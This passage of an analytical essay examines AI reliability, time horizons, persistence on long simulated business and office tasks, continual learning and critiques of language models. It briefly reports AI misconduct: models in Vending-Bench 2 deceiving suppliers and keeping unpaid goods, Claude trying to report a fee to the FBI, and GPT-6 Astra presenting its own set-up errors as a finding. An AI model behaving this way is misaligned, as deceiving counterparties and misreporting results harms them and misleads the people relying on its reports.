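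Human times are another source of error, because METR treats each task's length as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable:

- Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

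The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans also adds more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely increased between two and 30 minutes, then rose almost steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

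### From half the time to nearly always

A 50% success rate is far too low for many uses. Toby Ord offered a simple way to estimate the horizon at other success rates in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard, and it gives the agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

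S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 64% of the time on two-hour tasks.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but the measured gap is wider. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced METR's time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), about 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon.

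METR's own curve has a second number, β, which controls how steeply success falls with length:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.81. The table applies both curves to a 27-hour horizon, assuming newer models have the same β.

| Success rate | Task length with a constant hazard | Task length with GPT-5's β |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
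| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 20 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and nobody has measured them. A model would have to pass about 300 tasks in a row before we could be 95% confident that its success rate was above 99%, and about 3,000 for 99.9%. METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon partly because that would require many more tasks, and partly because a few broken tasks would distort the result.

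Even so, the table does not show a permanent barrier. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates and expects the same at higher success rates. If the horizons at all success rates double every 3.6 months, models would go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99% of the time in about 22 months with a constant hazard, or 29 months with GPT-5's β. Reaching 99.9% would take about three to four years. A stall in compute would probably lengthen these delays.

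### Whether risk changes during a task

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons might mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, but the curves can't establish this. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the same pattern appears when some tasks are harder than others. According to Zhao, Ord had concluded in 2026 that the risk of failure falls during a task, and had withdrawn the constant-hazard model.

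For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its hazard is constant within every task. Yet its overall success rate is 80% on 38-minute tasks and 50% on tasks of 2 hours 36 minutes, a ratio of about four, which is within METR's range. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, and the long tasks it completes are mostly easy ones.

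If the hazard is constant, completing the same task four times in a row is as risky as completing one task four times as long, so the horizon for four straight successes should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría that found this horizon to be only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Agents were more consistent than a constant hazard would predict, which in Zhao's model means that risk rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's later view.

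That conclusion also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption by giving two open reasoning models the same opening steps in a shorter and a longer task. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the shared steps when the whole task was twice as long. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists that the models had to search. The tasks were artificial, so the results may not hold for METR's tasks, but they show that length can make even the beginning of a task harder.

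### What larger models fixed and what they did not

Sinha and colleagues designed a task so simple that a lack of knowledge or planning could not explain failure. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

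All but the two smallest models, with 4 billion parameters each, were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy then fell quickly. Even for the best model, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, the chance of a run with no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69.

Larger models lasted for many more turns, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking with size. This is good evidence that scale improves reliability itself, because the task didn't require the larger models' extra knowledge. But each family had at most four sizes, which is too few to establish a scaling law.

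The researchers then tested two possible reasons why accuracy fell from turn to turn. The growing record of the conversation might have made the task harder, or the models might have been reacting to their own mistakes. To tell these apart, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

When the earlier answers were all correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect on turn 100, so greater size had largely eliminated the errors caused by length alone. But when the earlier answers included mistakes, these models made more mistakes themselves, and their error rate rose with the share of wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it results from pretraining, because a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

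The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering, which were no less accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have directed them toward a correct answer rather than a likely continuation. They may also have worked out each turn from scratch, since their reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns from the record also helped the other models, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully remove the effect.

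Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions, while R1, which has the same design, could do more than 100. In a test that set the bar at 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the chance of a mistake was the same at every step, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Gemini about one in 540.

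Larger models therefore still had the self-conditioning weakness, but a different training method removed it, at least on this task. That supports the argument from stubborn weaknesses, though developers were already using this method and could scale it further. The experiment was also much simpler than real work. Sinha and colleagues say that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, and Zhao's experiments show that reasoning models can still lose accuracy as tasks get longer.

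### Success rates in real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs are messier, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with an extrapolation of METR's trend, and argues that the gap is enormous. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

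The comparison exaggerates the gap with METR's measurements because METR's 27 hours is a 50% horizon. With GPT-5's β, the matching 80% horizon would be about five hours, still roughly 25 times OpenAI's internal figure. Some of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed as described, an objection Naam discusses. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% were impossible, it could not reach 80%.

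Performance on longer tasks has improved quickly even inside these companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. If an agent completes nearly half of such tasks but reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, its success rate falls very gradually as tasks get longer. It fails at many short tasks and completes many long ones, so length alone is a poor guide to when a user can trust it.

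### Guessing

A model that admits when it doesn't know is safer to use than one that guesses, even if both know the same amount. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed on, out of those it could not answer correctly.

The rates differ widely among leading models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, which Artificial Analysis published the previous month, reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

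Suppose two models can each correctly answer half of a set of questions. A user would get 29.5 wrong answers per 100 questions from the model that guesses on 59% of the rest, so about 63% of its answers would be right. The model that guesses on 4% would give two wrong answers, and 96% of its answers would be right.

Companies rarely publish the size of their models, so we can't compare these rates directly with training compute. But all four models came from leading developers in the same season, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable, guessed most often. Scale doesn't easily explain a roughly 15-fold range among them. Training choices are a more likely cause, though the firm's results don't identify which ones.

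Changing the rewards used in training is an obvious candidate for making models more reliable. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing can only raise the model's score. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing raises the score on average only when the model is more than 75% sure. A developer can make this change without a larger model or a new architecture. The drawback is that a model may decline questions it could have answered correctly. The hallucination rate doesn't measure this, since a model that declined every question would never hallucinate.

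### A larger model or a better check

We can roughly estimate how much compute high reliability would take through scale alone. If a model is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, raising its success rate from 50% to 99% means cutting its error rate 69-fold. Suppose the error rate fell as slowly as the part of pretraining loss that scaling can reduce, by about a third for every tenfold increase in compute. The cut would then take about ten billion times as much compute, which is infeasible.

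Historically, AI has improved much more than that as compute grew. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while training compute for leading language models grew about fivefold a year. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore came with a horizon about 5.5 times as long. At that rate, a 69-fold improvement would need about 300 times as much compute. But those years also brought better algorithms, reasoning models and more inference compute, so we can't credit the whole improvement to scale. The gap between 300 and ten billion suggests that much of the gain in reliability came from factors other than scale.

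Checking a model's work can achieve similar gains without changing the model. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and a checker catches and repairs 90% of them, about 0.1% of steps remain wrong, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to about 690. Programs that run software tests or verify mathematical proofs can check work well. Many other tasks have no such checker, which also limits RL.

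Another option is to attempt each step several times and take the majority answer. If three attempts are independent and each has a 1% error rate, the majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time, which gives a horizon of about 2,300 steps. But if all three attempts share half of their errors, the horizon is only about 136 steps. Shared errors seem to be common. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting brought only marginal gains, and Zhao reports that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Repeated attempts therefore help most on tasks that a model sometimes solves and don't help on tasks it never solves.

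The case for scale is strongest where mistakes are easy to notice and undo, because users can benefit from a longer 50% horizon immediately. Where a single failure would do serious harm, users would still wait years for enough reliability, even if the horizon grew quickly. Checking the model's work, or having it decline tasks it would probably fail, can help sooner. If GPT-5 could have recognised the third of two-hour tasks that it always solved and declined the rest, it would have been almost perfectly reliable on those it accepted, but it would have done only a third of the work.

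## Whether AI can persist at long work and learn from it

Tests of reliability usually start each task from scratch, but many jobs last for months, and people get better at them as they go. Persisting at such work can mean two things. One is finishing a long task without losing track of the goal or giving up, and the other is carrying lessons from one task to the next, which researchers call continual learning. A builder who finishes a six-month project but repeats its mistakes on the next one persists only in the first sense.

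### Fixed parameters and a finite context

A standard language model stores what it learns during training in its parameters, which stay fixed afterward. During use, new information reaches the model only through its context, the text it can read while producing the next token. After a conversation ends, the model can't use anything from it unless other software saves the text and supplies it again.

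The context can't grow indefinitely, partly because a longer context needs more computation and memory. In a standard transformer, each new token draws on stored data about every earlier token, so a context ten times as long takes about 100 times as many comparisons. The stored data also takes up memory. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stores two lists of 1,024 numbers for each token in each of its 126 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte per token, so a million tokens would need 516 gigabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of six H100 chips.

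Models also tend to perform worse as the context fills, because the relevant facts make up a smaller share of it. This weakness has been shrinking, as GPT-5.2's large gain on long documents showed. But a task that runs for weeks produces more text than any context can hold, so the software around the model has to delete or summarise the older text, leaving the model with only a partial record of what it has done.

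### The simulated shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built one of the first tests of long work, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). Each model started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. It had to find suppliers, order by email, stock the machine and set prices. A typical run used about 25 million tokens, but the model saw only the latest 30,000 at any time, though it could save notes.

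Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

Most failures began when the model tried to stock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude instead declared the business closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini wrote its commands in the wrong format for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation stopped.

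A full context did not explain these breakdowns. Claude went on selling for an average of 51 days after its context had filled, and across nine models the day the context filled was almost unrelated to the day sales stopped, with a correlation of 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson let it see more of its history. The main weakness was failing to recover from a wrong belief about the situation, which a longer memory can just as easily preserve.

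The current version of the test is harder. Epoch AI's short description, *Vending-Bench 2*, lists dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. A slide on an AI Engineer conference page (2026) puts a run at about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other agent tests it lists. An unofficial summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, reports that a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a run but can access only 69,000 at once, or about a thousandth of its output.

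Models now do much better than they did in 2025, even allowing for the change of test. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average balances after a simulated year that began with $500:

| Model | Final balance | Multiple of starting money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
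| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

The best of these averages are good evidence of persistence in the first sense, because a model that abandoned the business in the spring could not multiply its money thirtyfold. They are still far below the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, though that is an estimate and not something a person achieved. Much of the gap probably reflects business skill rather than a failure to keep going.

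The ranking of the models is a less certain guide. Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5, but the difference is within the margin of error of about $2,100 either way that the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists for Opus 5. The score also rewards dishonesty. All three models new to the September test deceived their suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

A model may need little memory to keep pursuing a goal if its environment records what has happened. In *AhaBench*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulated business in which the model saw its instructions, the current state of the shop and summaries of at most eight recent steps. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.1 all completed the year in all five runs, with average profits above $2,400. Hy3 Preview made a profit on average but completed only one run, because it usually stopped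 ordering stock.

### Twenty machines and a simple rival

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested persistence in a larger business with 20 machines, one warehouse and 1,372 products. It based customer demand on real sales records. Each model started with 40,000 yuan and ran the business for 180 simulated days. Orders took about three days to arrive, and each staff visit to a machine cost 35 yuan.

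All 15 runs, three for each of five models, ended with more than the starting capital. None collapsed like the worst runs of 2025. But four of the five models did worse than an ordinary program that followed fixed rules for ordering, stocking and pricing, which finished with 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 309,000 yuan, and the other four with between 92,000 and 148,000.

Most of the mistakes were ones a careless manager would make. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, when the warehouse already held 2,158. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid for a visit to a machine that had earned only 5 yuan since the previous day, and added four items.

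Results differ just as widely in office work. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour workdays, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%. With gaps that large, an average across models is a poor measure of what the best ones can do.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

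Simulations have fixed rules and a single score, which most jobs lack. Epoch AI therefore tried models on its own staff's work, such as planning research, designing graphics and drafting short articles. The October 2026 round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked each result against the requirements they would apply to a colleague (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

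Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's capability index.

In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. This failure of persistence is less obvious than writing to the FBI, because the model keeps to its goal but stops before the work is good enough. In an example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Checking the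 set-up again would have exposed the error.

The November models also preferred their own output to better human work. If a model can't recognize a better version, asking it to revise its draft is unlikely to help much. Adding a separate checker or a human editor might help, but that would be a change to the system around the model.

The "none on any task" result is less harsh than it sounds because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic charting task in October after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on most first tries, and now partly automates that step. Because the test keeps only tasks that models haven't mastered, they could keep failing it while steadily improving.

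Most of the visible progress in the first sense of persistence has come from better models. The models that did well in the simulated shops had fixed parameters and fairly simple note-taking tools, so they did not need a new way of learning. Progress was also quick in the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, where Mantell and Stewart report that the best models went from struggling to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty in six months.

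These results don't show how much of the improvement came from model size and how much from better training, and some of it came from engineering. In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic had a model run a real shop, which lost money at first and later did better. But IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that they had changed the model, its instructions, its tools and the division of roles together, so nobody can say which change mattered most.

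### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for the importance of the second sense in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People are valuable at work mainly because they improve with practice. They build up context, study their own failures and find small efficiencies.
2. Language models do not improve this way. Users are stuck with the abilities a model has on the first day.
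3. Workarounds such as longer instructions, written notes and custom RL come nowhere near replacing this kind of learning.
4. Therefore models will take over only a small part of office work until someone solves continual learning, even if they are very capable in other respects.

Patel based this partly on more than 100 hours spent trying to get models to help produce his podcast. He found them mediocre at short language tasks that should have suited them, and he could not coach them as he would a new employee. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving written advice to the next, who has never played and could not learn from notes alone, however good they were.

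The usual reply disputes the third step. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a new employee reads or hears about 2 million words in six months of full-time work, or nearly 3 million tokens. Several leading models already accept about a million tokens at once. A model could read the documents and past corrections before each task and consult its notes for whatever didn't fit, and the developer could retrain it every few months.

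Patel accepted that a model can pick up a user's preferences during a session, but he thought a written summary loses much of this, especially outside programming. Frequent retraining is difficult because a developer usually serves one model to many customers, who don't want it to learn their secrets or each other's habits. Patel also pointed out that a model needs far more examples than a person does to learn a skill, and a single office may never produce that many.

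The first step is also questionable, because a sufficiently able model can be worth employing even if it never improves. New employees spend part of their early months learning things that a model already knows. In AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol earned far more than the rule-based program, even though its daily gains were smaller near the end of the run than near the beginning. Continual learning matters most when a job depends on local knowledge, such as what a particular editor likes or which supplier tends to be late.

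### What models learn from their context

AhaBench tests the third step more directly, by keeping a later task fixed and changing the experience before it. In one part, the model has up to 20 questions to work out the hidden explanation of a strange story. It first plays six stories with fewer and fewer hints, and can then reread their solutions. It plays a seventh with no hints, and the researchers compare its score with a separate attempt at that story without the first six.

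With experience, Qwen 3.6 Plus rose from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100, the only gain among five models that was clearly more than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest final score, 44.4, but gained only 2.8 points from experience, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 9.8. Hints about the story itself raised scores much more, by 39 to 57 points on average. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these models "are not yet continual learners".

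Another part of AhaBench tests whether a model can apply a calculation it has been taught to new inputs. Qwen solved 94% of the new problems when the lesson included an explanation and working code, but only 6% when it included just the correct answer. GPT-5.4 solved 78% and 34%, respectively. Reusing a written procedure is much easier than working one out from an example, and some of the success with the fuller lessons may come from running the supplied code again.

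Notes may therefore work well when someone has already put the lesson into words, but no one has done that for much of what an employee learns. The models in AhaBench date from the first half of 2026 or earlier and are weaker than today's best, so its scores will be out of date sooner than its method.

AutoVend provides newer but less controlled evidence. Shi and colleagues found that daily growth in assets was lower late in the run (days 136 to 165) than early on (days 16 to 45) in 13 of the 15 runs. Conditions in the simulation also changed, so the decline doesn't establish that the models learned nothing. More tellingly, on day 163 GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three. It corrected the error at once, but repeated the same impossible plan on day 168.

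### External memory and compression

The simplest way for a model to keep a lesson for later tasks is to store it as text. A program saves each note with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning. Notes on similar subjects have similar embeddings. Before the next task, the program embeds the new request, finds the notes with the closest embeddings and adds them to the model's context. Vending-Bench gave models this kind of search along with a plain notepad.

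When a model's context is nearly full, compression, often called compaction, replaces the old transcript with a summary the model writes. If 200,000 tokens become 2,000, the model has to choose which 1% to keep before it is clear what the rest of the task will require. AutoVend reduced the risk of losing needed information with a notebook that compaction left untouched.

After storing a lesson, a model still has to retrieve it at the right moment and use it. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself long daily summaries but never reread them. Similarly, GLM repeated its error in AutoVend even though it had a notebook and the feedback it needed to avoid the second mistake.

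Software can sometimes track past results more dependably than a model can. AutoVend's rule-based program recalculated demand from the previous 30 days of sales and adjusted its orders. This narrow kind of learning from experience used no neural network, yet the program beat four of the five models. A model that can write such a program could get the same benefit. The approach suits quantities and explicit rules, such as stock levels or delivery times, and helps less with taste or judgement.

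### Updating the parameters

Continued training could store lessons that are hard to write down. Its main problem is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. Most parameters contribute to many skills, so updating them using only new examples can damage the old skills.

A network with two parameters, a and b, can show how this happens. Suppose an old task needs a to equal 1, a new task needs a + b to equal 3, and training on the old task has left a = 1 and b = 0. Both parameters affect the sum equally, so ordinary training on the new task raises both by the same amount and stops at a = 2 and b = 1. The network can now do the new task but not the old one, although a = 1 and b = 2 would have worked for both.

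One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. It works well when the developer still has suitable examples, but it adds computation to every update. Another is to make important parameters harder to change. In 2017 Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, elastic weight consolidation, which minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the protection. In the example, F is large for a and zero for b, so training keeps a at its old value and moves b to 2. But each protected skill leaves the parameters less free to change for the next one.

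A developer can also freeze the original model and train a small add-on called an adapter. A 10,000 × 10,000 layer has 100 million parameters. An adapter made of two matrices, each 10,000 × 10, has 200,000, or 0.2% as many. Each customer could have a separate adapter, and removing it would restore the original model exactly. But one adapter that learns many things in turn can still forget the earlier ones.

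*Self-Adapting Language Models*, a 2025 study from MIT, tested a model that wrote its own training material. The model read a passage, wrote study notes about it and trained on them, then answered questions without seeing the passage. Its accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. As the model trained on more passages one after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones. A model can therefore be updated during use, but this method did not solve forgetting.

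### Architectures with a learned memory

A more radical option is to build a memory that learns into the model. Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, adds a small network whose parameters change while the model reads. For each token, the model produces a key k and a value v, and the memory network M learns to return v when given k. The update has two parts:

S_t = ηS_{t−1} − θ∇‖M_{t−1}(k_t) − v_t‖²

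M_t = (1 − α)M_{t−1} + S_t

∇ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the memory would increase its error most. An association changes the memory more when it is surprising, meaning that the memory predicts it poorly. θ sets the size of each step, η sets how much of the previous change carries forward, and α sets how fast old content fades. If the memory is a single number that starts at 0, the key and the value are both 1, θ is 0.25, and η and α are 0, the first exposure moves the memory to 0.5 and the second moves it to 0.75.

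The memory stays the same size however much the model reads, so the computation per token does not grow as it does with attention. However, the network has to compress what it stores and may lose exact details. The experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters and tested recall within long sequences, so they bear more directly on the first sense of persistence than on learning that lasts from one job to the next.

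Nested learning, which a related Google team presented in November 2025, targets the second more directly. It treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Some parts change with almost every token, while others change only after many thousands. The fast parts can absorb new details, and the slow parts can keep older knowledge from being overwritten. The team's test model, Hope, did better than comparable designs on language and long-context tests, but it was tested only at sizes up to about 1.3 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model.

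Small models can show that a method works in principle, but not that it will improve a leading model enough to justify the cost. Notes and compression have a practical advantage because a company can add them to any model, and a user can read, correct or delete what they contain. A lesson stored across millions of parameters is much harder to inspect, and every update could change behaviour the developer has already tested.

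### What stronger models gain without new methods

Stronger models get more from the same experience, at least in some respects. In AhaBench's calculation lessons, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved about a third of the new problems after seeing only the answer to an example, while the other five models solved 10% or fewer. Some of that lead came from prior ability, but both models also improved with experience, without any change to their parameters. On the problems that GPT-5.4 answered under every condition, it solved 56.5% with no lesson and 73.9% after seeing the example's answer. Gemini went from 37.5% to 62.5%.

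The puzzle results suggest otherwise, since Gemini scored highest but learned little. Continual learning does not seem to come automatically with general ability. However, five models are too few to establish a trend, and developers have not disclosed the size of most of them.

Patel's third step looks too strong for lessons that someone can write down or a program can calculate, since engineering around the model already works for those when the model consults the record. For skills that are hard to describe, the evidence favours a change in how models learn, because neither notes nor greater ability has reliably improved them. This conclusion is weaker than Patel's because it leaves open how much office work depends on such skills.

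AhaBench could help settle the matter. Its rules allow agents that keep notes, build libraries of skills or update their parameters, but the first results cover only models with fixed parameters. If the same model learned more on the later tasks by updating its parameters than by keeping notes, and kept its old skills, that would be much better evidence for a new method than another long run in which a more capable model earned more money.

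## How new methods are found, and how soon they might come

Several well-known researchers think that language models are the wrong foundation for human-level AI and that scaling will not change this, though they disagree about what is missing. If any of them is right, progress will eventually depend on finding a better method, but that does not by itself mean a long wait.

### Four arguments against language models

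The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on cases that don't. Because unfamiliar cases keep arising, he thinks a dependable system also needs explicit rules that apply to anything, as the rules of algebra do. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, its answers still ended in 0, whereas a person would have seen at once that the rule was to copy the number.

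The best reply is that training data now covers so much that fewer useful tasks fall far outside it. Models can also write and run programs, which gives them the kind of rules Marcus has in mind. He sees this as vindication, because he had long recommended combining neural networks with symbolic software. He is at least partly right, but developers added the software to language models without having to replace them.

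Marcus's forecasts have a mixed record. In March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", mainly in reliability and understanding, and GPT-4 appeared a year later. In March 2024 he correctly predicted that the year would bring several models at GPT-4's level, but no GPT-5 and no robust solution to hallucinations. He also offered in 2022 to bet that AI would still fail at least three of five tasks in 2029. The tasks included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. AI systems can now convert some very hard proofs this way.

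Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves. That comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. He wants to build a world model instead, a network that predicts the consequences of actions in an abstract form and ignores unpredictable details. A planner could use these predictions to choose among possible actions.

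Language models have learned more about the physical world from text than LeCun expected. In January 2022 he said that no text explained that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In 2023 he also argued that errors accumulate with every token, so long answers were bound to go wrong. Reasoning models have since become more accurate by writing much longer answers.

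But handling objects is harder than describing how they move, and LeCun's approach has had some success at handling them. In 2025 Meta trained a world model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. In January 2025 LeCun predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central part of an AI system. Nearly two years later they are still central, but his prediction has about three years left to come true. The blog post *Beyond scaling* describes his new venture as a $1.03 billion bet against language models.

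Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to the way language models learn. He set out his argument in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn how to achieve goals.
2. An agent learns this by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting.
3. Pretraining teaches a model what a person would say next, which doesn't tell it whether an action achieved anything.
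4. Language models are therefore a poor starting point, and systems that learn from their own experience will overtake them.

One reply is that developers now add the missing feedback through RL, which pretraining makes possible by giving the model its first occasional successes. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge has usually held systems back in the end. His view held in Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from human games and then lost 100 games to nil to a 2017 successor that used none. But few jobs are as self-contained as Go, and an agent that started office work with no human knowledge would almost never do anything worth rewarding.

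Sutton gave no date for his prediction, so nobody can score it yet. The growth of RL since 2024 fits it, but the models stop learning when developers release them, so they still lack the continual learning that he considers essential.

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that language models can go very far beyond what people already know. He argues that people invented language, mathematics and science without a teacher to supply examples, by forming concepts, storing them permanently and building further concepts on top. In his view, a language model gets its concepts from human writing and can combine them in new ways within its context, but it doesn't keep building on the results. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes expects a different and "far more powerful and compute-efficient" kind of AI to emerge suddenly.

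Mathematics has since provided the strongest evidence against such a low ceiling. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that other AI proofs have quickly followed, including some from Google.

The proof leaves open whether language models can form new concepts. Its first version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, ran to 17.4 million lines, several times the size of Lean's main library of mathematics. That length suggests persistence at least as much as a compact new idea. Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, so most of the length was unnecessary. A human mathematician also took part, and mathematics suits current methods unusually well because a computer can check every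 step. Still, anyone who thought language models could only rearrange what mathematicians already knew would have had trouble predicting this proof.

### The AI100 panel and Sutskever's age of research

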